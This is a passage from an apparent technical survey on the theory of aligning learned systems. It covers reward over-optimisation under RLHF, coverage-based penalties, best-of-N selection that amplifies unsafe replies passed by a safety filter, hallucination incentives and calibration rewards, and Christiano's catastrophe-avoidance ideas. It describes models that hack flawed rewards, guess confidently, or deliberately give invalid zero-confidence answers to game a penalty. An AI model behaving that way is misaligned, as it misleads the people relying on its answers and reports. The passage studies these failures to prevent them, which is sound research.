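When people's choices do reveal the gaps, Wang and colleagues reduce preference learning to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the learner needs the reward for an episode, the interface checks whether these functions give it roughly the same value. If they do, the interface returns that value without asking anyone. Otherwise, people compare the episode several times with one fixed reference episode, and the interface converts the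 share of wins into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

The learner needs no more episodes than it would with ordinary rewards, and the number of human comparisons does not grow with the number of episodes. The theorem assumes realizability and a known link function whose slope is at least α > 0. The number of comparisons scales as 1/α². For the logistic curve, α is about 0.2 if rewards differ by at most 1, but only 0.0066 if they can differ by 5, so the wider range multiplies the number of comparisons by about 870.

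The theorem also requires a learner that tolerates small errors in the rewards, and these errors must be small in every episode, not just on average. The interface can meet this requirement because it collects more human comparisons whenever the remaining reward functions disagree. Ordinary RLHF trains on a fixed set of comparisons, which controls only the average error.

No reward function fits preferences that form a cycle, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found such cycles in human data. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. If preferences depend only on how an episode ends, two copies of a no-regret learner can find it by competing with each other. The theorem turns a bound on regret in the base problem into a guarantee about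 preferences. For example, if each copy's regret over K episodes is at most √K, then after 160,000 episodes the resulting policy loses to any other policy at most 50.5% of the time.

### How a small average error grows

Suppose the reward model scores every reply correctly except one, which tells patients to stop taking their medication. The reference model gives this reply with probability 0.001. The reply's true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 1, higher than any other reply. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's replies is only 0.001 × 1² = 0.001, but a policy that maximises the score gives this reply every time, which is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

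To bound the damage, let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which the policy changes a reply's probability, and let Δ(y) be the error in its score. The policy's average error is at most the average of w × |Δ| over the reference model's replies. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of w² times the square root of the average of Δ². Therefore

overestimate of the policy's reward ≤ √(C × mean squared error),

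where C, the coverage coefficient, is the average of w² over the reference model's replies. C is 1 for the reference model itself and rises as a policy concentrates on replies that are rare in the data. In the example, w is 1,000 for the bad reply and 0 for all others, so C = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The bound is √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, exactly the overestimate.

This bound passes the test for survival if C stays below a fixed limit. But training a policy without restraint can make C as large as one divided by the reference model's probability of the rarest reply, and any single long reply has a tiny probability. Good coverage is also necessary for methods that can only sample from the reference model and consult a flawed reward model. For any such method, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem in which the method falls short of some policy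 with a coefficient of at most C by at least ¼√(C × error).

New comparisons of the current policy's replies would help, as DAgger's new labels did in imitation learning. People would reject the bad reply once the policy began to favour it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that such online feedback mitigates over-optimisation but is often too costly to collect.

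### Penalties that measure the risk

To test the penalties, suppose 10% of the reference model's replies are good, with a reward of 0.8, 89.9% are ordinary, with a reward of 0.5, and the remaining 0.1% are the bad reply. The reference model's average reward is 0.53, and the best policy, which always gives a good reply, earns 0.8. The table compares the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, β × (C − 1)/2, which penalizes the policy directly for poor coverage.

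| β | Bad replies, KL | True reward, KL | Bad replies, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.67 | 0.6% | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.52 | 1.0% | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.004 | 2.0% | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 21% | 0.63 |

With the best β, the KL penalty reaches a true reward of 0.68 and the chi-squared penalty reaches 0.79. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reply's probability can grow by a factor of up to e^(1/β) under the KL penalty, but only up to 1 + 1/β under the chi-squared penalty. At β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

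The chi-squared penalty works because it grows with the possible overestimate. That overestimate is at most √(C × error), which is never more than βC/2 + error/(2β). Subtracting both terms from a policy's score therefore gives a lower limit on its true reward. The second term is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised score maximises this lower limit. Choosing the policy with the best guaranteed value is called pessimism.

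The chosen policy therefore falls short of any comparison policy by at most 2√(C × error), where C is now the comparison policy's coefficient and β is tuned to it. For the policy that always gives a good reply, C is 10, so the shortfall is at most 0.2. The bad reply's coefficient of 1,000 no longer affects the bound. However, the hospital does not know C or the error in advance, and the last row of the table shows what happens if it sets β too low.

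Huang, Zhan and colleagues add this penalty to DPO with a one-line change, replacing log w with w + log w. The guarantee for their method depends on the coverage of the policy one wants to match, while DPO's depends on the worst coverage among all candidate policies. They also give an example in which no value of β makes DPO perform comparably.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

In the KL columns, weakening the penalty first raises the true reward from 0.53 to 0.68 and then makes it collapse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised imperfect rewards in many small Markov decision processes, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

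The explanation is geometric. How often a policy takes each action in each state defines a point in a shape with flat sides, and each reward defines a direction in that space. Moving the policy in the direction of the imperfect reward also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

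If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training can stop as soon as the imperfect reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the reward vector. Training past that point would lower some possible true reward within the permitted angle. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

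A low average error does not guarantee the angle that this rule requires. If each of the hospital's three kinds of reply were a single reply, the angle between their true rewards and their scores would be about 122 degrees, even though the mean squared error is 0.001. The angle does not depend on how rare the bad reply is in the data.

### Choosing the best of N replies

Best-of-N sampling leaves the reference model unchanged. For each message, the model writes N replies, and the hospital sends the one with the highest score. In the example, the bad reply scores highest, so the hospital sends it whenever it is among the N.

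| N | Bad replies sent | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.69 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Sampling N replies can multiply the probability of any reply by at most N. C is therefore at most N, and the overestimate is at most √(N × error). A larger N also makes a good reply more likely to be among the candidates, so the best N balances the two effects. Huang and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that, ignoring logarithms, the regret at this N is generally on the order of the cube root of C × error, instead of the square root. With C = 10 and an error of one in a million, that is about 0.02 instead of 0.003.

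Best-of-N does reach the square root if the comparison policy never multiplies any reply's probability by more than a modest factor. A policy that always gives a good reply multiplies probabilities by only 10, so the method does well here at N = 35. In practice the hospital would not know at which N performance peaks, and that N may differ from message to message.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm draws N replies and then accepts or rejects them at random so that the result approximates the chi-squared policy. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

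#### Selection after a safety filter

The hospital could run a safety filter on the N replies and choose the highest-scoring one that passes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that this choice can favour unsafe replies that the filter wrongly passed. If such replies make up a share ε of all replies, and the reward model scores them above every safe reply, the probability of sending an unsafe one is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1% and N at 100, that probability is 63%.

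This can happen even if unsafe replies don't score higher on average. In one simulation, 39% of replies were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and also passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe replies that passed had a true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the safe ones, but their scores were five times as noisy. The share of unsafe replies among those selected rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

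With real language models, the effect was smaller and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 replies to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard and used a separate classifier to judge the reply the reward model selected. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8% using the same replies and filter. At N = 256, only 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe share came from prompts for which no safe reply had passed the filter. In the other failures, an unsafe reply had outscored every safe one.

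A chi-squared penalty limits this amplification. If a share κ of the replies that pass the filter is unsafe, the share after selection is at most κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)), where C measures coverage relative to the replies that passed. With κ at 1% and C at 2, the limit is 11%. The penalty cannot remove unsafe replies that the filter admitted, and it can make a favourable reward model less effective. With Skywork, the penalised method selected unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. The hospital therefore needs to test its filter on the replies that selection picks, rather than on randomly chosen ones.

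### When people want different things

Everything so far assumes one true reward that all the comparisons reflect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop this assumption. They give each user their own utility between 0 and 1 for every reply. The probability that a user prefers a reply with utility u to one with utility v is σ(s(u − v)), so a larger s means that users choose more consistently. At s = 5, a user who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

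Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose one of many possible replies contains a drug warning that is vital to 19.9% of patients. These patients value that reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining patients value it at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. At s = 5, the reply with the warning wins half of its comparisons with any other reply, because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority rejects it only slightly more often than not. The comparisons then look like coin tosses and don't distinguish this reply from the others, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

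With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10. The next table gives the bounds for large s. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s, at most of order s² | at least exponential in s |
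| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |

The exponential loss arises when the replies in the comparisons differ from those the policy can give. Suppose s = 10 and there are three replies, a, b and c. One user in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Almost all comparisons involve c, which nearly always wins, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because the few users who value b nearly always choose it over c. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference model almost never gives c, and the KL limit prevents the policy from changing that, the policy gives b, whose average utility is 1/500 of a's.

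If the pairs are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even when s is fixed. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, fits the same kind of score to its users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning from human feedback does not fit a reward. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy within the KL limit, as the von Neumann winner does among all policies. The proof of its guarantee replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For utilities between 0 and 1,

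σ(s(u − v)) − ½ ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s.

Let u be the utility of the Nash policy's reply and v that of the best permitted policy's reply. Averaged over users and replies, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The best permitted policy's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which is the unavoidable factor. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the guarantee also holds when a KL penalty replaces the limit, provided the Nash policy is compared with policies that move no further from the reference model than it does.

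The guarantee covers the average over all users, so a particular group may do much worse. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend it to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even when the groups overlap. They do this by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A group's distortion approaches 1 if almost all its members share a favourite reply that the policy is allowed to give, but the factor of about s/2 remains if membership is unrelated to what people want.

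## Language models: from predicting text to being rewarded for answers

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss favours calibrated probabilities. Later stages reward the model for its answers instead, often in ways that do not favour calibration.

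Suppose that in the training text, "The patient's fever came from a" continues with "virus" 70% of the time and "bacterium" 30% of the time. A model that gives "virus" a probability of q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Raising q to 0.9 increases the loss from 0.61 to 0.76, and raising it to 1 makes the loss infinite.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that doesn't require a model to be the best possible predictor, which real models are not. Suppose a model generates a certain group of texts 60% of the time, but only 50% of the training text belongs to that group. Multiplying the probabilities of those texts by 2/3, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, brings the group's share down to 50% and lowers the loss by about 0.02. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to this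 multiplier equals the gap between the two percentages. So if training has reached a local minimum, the gap must be zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The paper applies this to the texts whose probability exceeds one particular threshold, which is a weaker condition than calibration at every probability.

### What a correctness reward leaves out

When a program can check the answer to a question, developers often train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, giving that answer earns an average reward of p, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore optimal even when p is only 1%.

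The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A policy can have zero regret on this reward and still state 100% confidence in answers that are right 5% of the time, so no transform f with f(0) = 0 can bound its calibration error by its regret. Maximizing the reward can also make the token probabilities miscalibrated. If three diagnoses are right with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the policy with the highest reward always names the first, so it gives a probability of 100% to an answer that is right 40% of the time.

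Benchmarks mostly work the same way. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning the probabilities it gave to the options A to D matched how often they were right. Its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

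Later measurements also show overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models of several families and sizes on mathematics problems. All had a calibration error above 0.3, mainly because they gave high confidence to wrong answers, and RLVR made the overconfidence worse. Training on human preferences can have a similar effect because reward models often favour confident answers, correct or not, according to work described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). The conversational format also contributes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

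These studies differ in what they measure. The argument about pretraining concerns the probabilities a model gives to tokens, but a patient reading a reply sees only the confidence stated in words. A base model may have good token probabilities and still be very bad at stating its confidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtract a penalty from the correctness reward:

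reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The penalty is the Brier score, another name for squared loss. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty exceeds its minimum, p(1 − p), by (q − p)². The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Reporting honestly (q = p) is optimal because it makes the last term zero, leaving an expected reward of p². For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, an honest report earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

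This reward passes the test for survival. Let p\* be the probability that the best available answer is right. The regret on a question is p\*² − p² + (q − p)², which is at least (p\* − p)² + (q − p)². So if the average regret is r, the average loss of accuracy and the average error in stated confidence are each at most √r. For r = 0.01, that limit is 0.1.

Other penalties can encourage a model to misreport its confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference |q − c|. The expected penalty is then p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q, so a model that is 60% sure minimises it by reporting 100%, and one that is 40% sure minimises it by reporting 0%.

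The logarithmic penalty makes honesty optimal, but it can also reward deliberate mistakes. An honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below about 65%. A certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model was usually unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy reached 34%. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse on ordinary factual questions.

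#### What happened in training

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table gives accuracy and the calibration error of stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

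| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

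The correctness reward alone reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA because the model's accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence, which was still above 90% for almost all answers. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose. The same model still looked well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, because about 90% of its answers there happened to be correct.

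Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. Its error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21, and its confidences in contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 1 on those datasets.

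*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that training for accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduces performance. In Damani and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point with each of three starting models. The drop could be larger on hard problems, where the combined reward, p², is nearly flat. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the combined one.

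### Making wrong answers cost something

A simpler repair leaves out the stated confidence and gives the model a reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with t stated in the question. The expected score of an answer that is right with probability p is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

so answering pays only if p is above t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. At a threshold of 75%, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 on average.

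The two repairs are closely related. Adding a constant and rescaling turns this score into one that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. Suppose t is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model's answer is submitted only if its stated confidence q is above t. A correct answer then scores q + (1 − q²)/2 on average, and a wrong one scores (1 − q²)/2. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. Their reward in effect covers every threshold at once, as the classifiers in Probing do.

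Stating the penalty can change which methods look worthwhile. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the safeguard |
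|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score under the penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Without the safeguard, all four models still guessed when told the penalty was 3 or 9, and they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

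### From generating statements to classifying them

Pretraining is an earlier source of guessing. Kalai and colleagues show this with a reduction in which generating text is the base problem and telling valid statements from false ones is the target problem. They consider V valid statements and E false ones, all plausible, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the classifier's test examples come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are drawn uniformly from the false statements. The classifier labels a statement "valid" if the language model generates it with probability above 1/E.

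Their theorem bounds how often the model generates false statements:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classifier's error − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the calibration gap from the pretraining argument, the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and in the training text.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If it accepts a false statement, the statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. If it rejects valid statements, they must be common in the training text even though the model gives each a probability of at most 1/E, the classifier's threshold. When δ is small, the model generates statements at or below this threshold about as often as the training text contains them. Valid statements make up at most V/E of this output, so the rest is false.

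A model asked for the birthday of someone the training data never mention might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know". The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it is wrong on half the test. If text about this person would always give a date, δ is zero, and by the theorem at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, of the model's answers are false. The actual share is 364/365, or 99.7%.

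#### Rare facts

Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern for a model to learn. For these facts, the share that appear exactly once in the training data predicts the error rate. This follows from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample of text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model gives birthdays for the people whose birthdays are missing as often as the text does, but it has to guess the dates.

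With N training examples, a calibrated model's error rate is at least the share of single appearances minus 2/E and minus (35 + 6 log N)/√N, where E is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. For birthdays with a 20% share, the minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The bound is nearly tight for large N, because a model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest has an error rate close to the share itself.

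Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of this result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They point out that their result gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that recur often or follow rules, such as arithmetic. Yet models have invented many references to books and articles, even though the titles of real ones usually appear repeatedly. The 2025 paper attributes some errors of this kind to poor models. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", however often both sentences appear in its training data.

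#### How far the assumptions reach

The assumption that the training text is free of errors makes the result stronger, since real text contains falsehoods for the model to copy. Other assumptions limit the result. The bound is useful only if false answers greatly outnumber valid ones. For a yes-or-no question, V/E is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee, although Kalai and colleagues have a separate bound for multiple choice. The rare-facts theorem also assumes each fact can be written in only one way. A long biography with one wrong date counts as false, just like one that is wrong throughout.

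The classifier in the theorem is built from the model's own probabilities and a fixed threshold. Its high error does not rule out another classifier that could recognise the false statements. A second model with access to a database might catch most of them, and the safeguard of answering twice catches some without outside help.

The term δ leaves the most room to escape the lower bound. A model that answers "I don't know" about the unknown birthday makes no false statement. But text about this person would always give a date, so δ is 1 and the lower bound disappears. A system that answers from a database and a calculator, and abstains on everything else, need never state a falsehood. In this sense a model can be truthful while poorly calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) conclude that aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

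That conclusion concerns how well the model's output matches the frequencies in its training text, and it doesn't require the model to overstate its confidence. A model could give a date with a stated confidence of 0.3%. That answer would be calibrated in the sense used by Damani and colleagues, although a grader who read only the date would almost always mark it wrong.

Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training text does not solve the problem by itself. A calibrated model learns how often to abstain from the text, but it needs to abstain specifically when it lacks the fact. If the text gives a date for 70% of obscure people, the model will give one for about 70% of those it knows nothing about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Penalizing errors makes abstention depend on the model's own chance of being right. If the hospital's model answers only when its calibrated confidence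 is above 90%, fewer than 10% of the answers it gives will be false, but some patients will get no answer.

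## Low average regret and irreparable mistakes

Paul Christiano's 2015 post *Online guarantees and AI control* describes how a predictor could meet its regret bound and still be wrong about everything important. Suppose the hospital wants a predictor that does at least as well as the best strategy a physician could follow. In a year, the predictor makes a million forecasts of a trivial detail, such as whether the last digit of a blood reading will be odd. Physicians can only guess, but the predictor has found a slight pattern and is right 51% of the time. It also makes 1,000 forecasts that decide who gets emergency surgery, and it gets all of them wrong when physicians would have gotten them all right.

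| Strategy | Trivial forecasts right | Surgery forecasts right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 500,000 | 1,000 | 501,000 |
| Predictor | 510,000 | 0 | 510,000 |
| Predictor for the trivial detail, physicians for surgery | 510,000 | 1,000 | 511,000 |

The predictor beats the physicians by 9,000 forecasts, so it easily meets the bound. Christiano thinks a real predictor would be very unlikely to behave like this, but the guarantee does not exclude it.

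The fix is to compare the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as every strategy that people could follow while consulting it. The last row of the table is one such modification, and the predictor's regret against it is 1,000. But the square root of a million is also 1,000, so a √T regret bound would still allow every surgery forecast to be wrong. Christiano expects regret in prediction to be smaller, growing with the logarithm of the number of strategies, because each outcome shows how well every strategy would have done. For a million strategies, that logarithm is about 14, so ignoring constants, the predictor could get about 14 surgery forecasts wrong. That is still too many if one mistake can be irreparable, and Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying.

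### From error rates to the chance of survival

A catastrophe is an error that later good performance cannot make up for. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 rounds, which is excellent by the standards of regret. If each error has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

A longer run makes this worse. Over 100 million rounds, √T growth allows 10,000 errors. The error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the chance of survival falls to practically zero. For a 99% chance of survival, the system can make only one error, no matter how many rounds it runs. Limits on average cost have the same weakness.

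In a later forum discussion, a commenter asked Christiano whether a good regret bound would protect a system against changes in its inputs, since the bound holds for any sequence. Christiano replied that the bound covers only average performance over a long sequence. He said that after deployment the system could do arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data, which usually comes too late if there has already been a catastrophe. The commenter then suggested using up the permitted regret during training, so that little would remain afterwards. Christiano thought this infeasible because developers would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. They agreed that if a system's regret is 1,000 below its bound, its next 1,000 answers could all be wrong.

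Christiano wants to use average guarantees only for tasks that people can repeat, such as having one model search for inputs on which another model fails. If each search misses a flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others, three searches will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. A regret bound does not guarantee independence, so the developers in the commenter's example would need 1,001 searches to be certain that at least one is good. Christiano expects these searches to take a tiny fraction of the total training time.

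In another post, *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano works out when a regret bound is enough. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome if the system is aligned from then on, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before it can retrain on the results. The goal is for the system's total over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most on the order of ρk√T. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the shortfall is at most about 10,000, or 1% of the total if each decision is worth 1. If a single decision could destroy the whole total, ρ would be 1,000,000 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues relies on a similar condition.

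The √T bound requires a convex loss. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof. Even when each decision has low stakes, the overall risk can be high, because a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

### Searching for catastrophes in advance

In 2016, Christiano proposed a model of learning for high-stakes decisions. The system earns rewards over a series of episodes, but a single catastrophe in real use counts as complete failure. An algorithm therefore has two scores, its probability of catastrophe and its reward if none occurs. During training, the developers can show any record of an episode, real or invented, to a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic, but in real use there is no time to ask the judge.

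A record should count as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation it could plausibly face. Christiano assumes that some policy never produces such a record, whatever happens. Before each episode, the developers search all possible situations for one where the current policy would cause a catastrophe. If they find one, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain, and search again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections, as in Montasser and colleagues' procedure for learners with a mistake bound.

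The search is the main difficulty. If each of 20 steps can bring any of ten charts, there are 10²⁰ sequences to check. Christiano suggests training a second model to look for catastrophes instead, but this model may miss some.

Choosing a suitable judge is also difficult. One commenter pointed out that if nature can cause a disaster whatever the system does, no policy is safe by a standard based only on outcomes, so the judge must assess the decisions too. A powerful system might also take catastrophic actions that look harmless to people, so Christiano proposes a judge made up of both people and AI.

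### Why trial and error is not enough

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study learners that cannot practice beforehand. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why such learners need some kind of assistance. The learner first chooses between two actions, without knowing which one leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and which to low reward forever (Hell). If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per round and Hell gives 0, a random choice loses half the possible reward on average, and any other rule loses at least that much in one of the two possible arrangements.

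Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every mistake or that the environment resets. Another way is to measure regret from wherever the learner has ended up, as standard online learning does by scoring the learner and the best policy on the same inputs. A learner in Hell then has no regret, because every action there is equally good.

Kosoy (2019) adds in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that learners built for low regret of this kind in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. SquareCB repeatedly tries treatments that look worse, so it would also enter a trap if one of them were fatal.

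### Asking a mentor before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner consult a mentor. For each patient, the agent either chooses a treatment or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. (DAgger, by contrast, lets the learner act and collects the expert's answers afterwards.) Let μ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving T rounds is the product

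μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Total regret, not just the average per round, has to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. To reduce the chance of survival by at most one percentage point over a million rounds, the agent can add an average risk of only about one in 100 million per round. Total regret can be smaller in longer runs because the agent uses T to decide how cautious to be from the start. The agent never observes μ, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

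The mentor's answers are useful for other patients only if similar cases call for similar treatment. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Suppose the mentor chose a treatment for one patient. Under this assumption, giving a second patient that treatment instead of the mentor's choice for them changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two patients' charts.

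#### When a few questions are not enough

The 2024 paper proves that, even with this assumption, no algorithm can succeed in general if the share of patients it asks about goes to zero. Suppose each chart has one reading between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two treatments is perfectly safe. With L = 1, the other treatment has a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the algorithm learns nothing about the next section from an answer about this one.

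If the agent asks about 1,000 of a million patients, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is wrong for about 450,000 patients, and each error has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal. The chance that none of these errors is fatal is about 1 in 100,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

An agent could solve this particular case with 10,000 questions by asking once in each section. In the general proof, the number of sections depends on the algorithm and is far larger than the number of questions but far smaller than the number of patients. The agent's chance of survival then goes to zero as T grows. If there were as many sections as patients, each error would do so little harm that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of survival.

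### Three reductions

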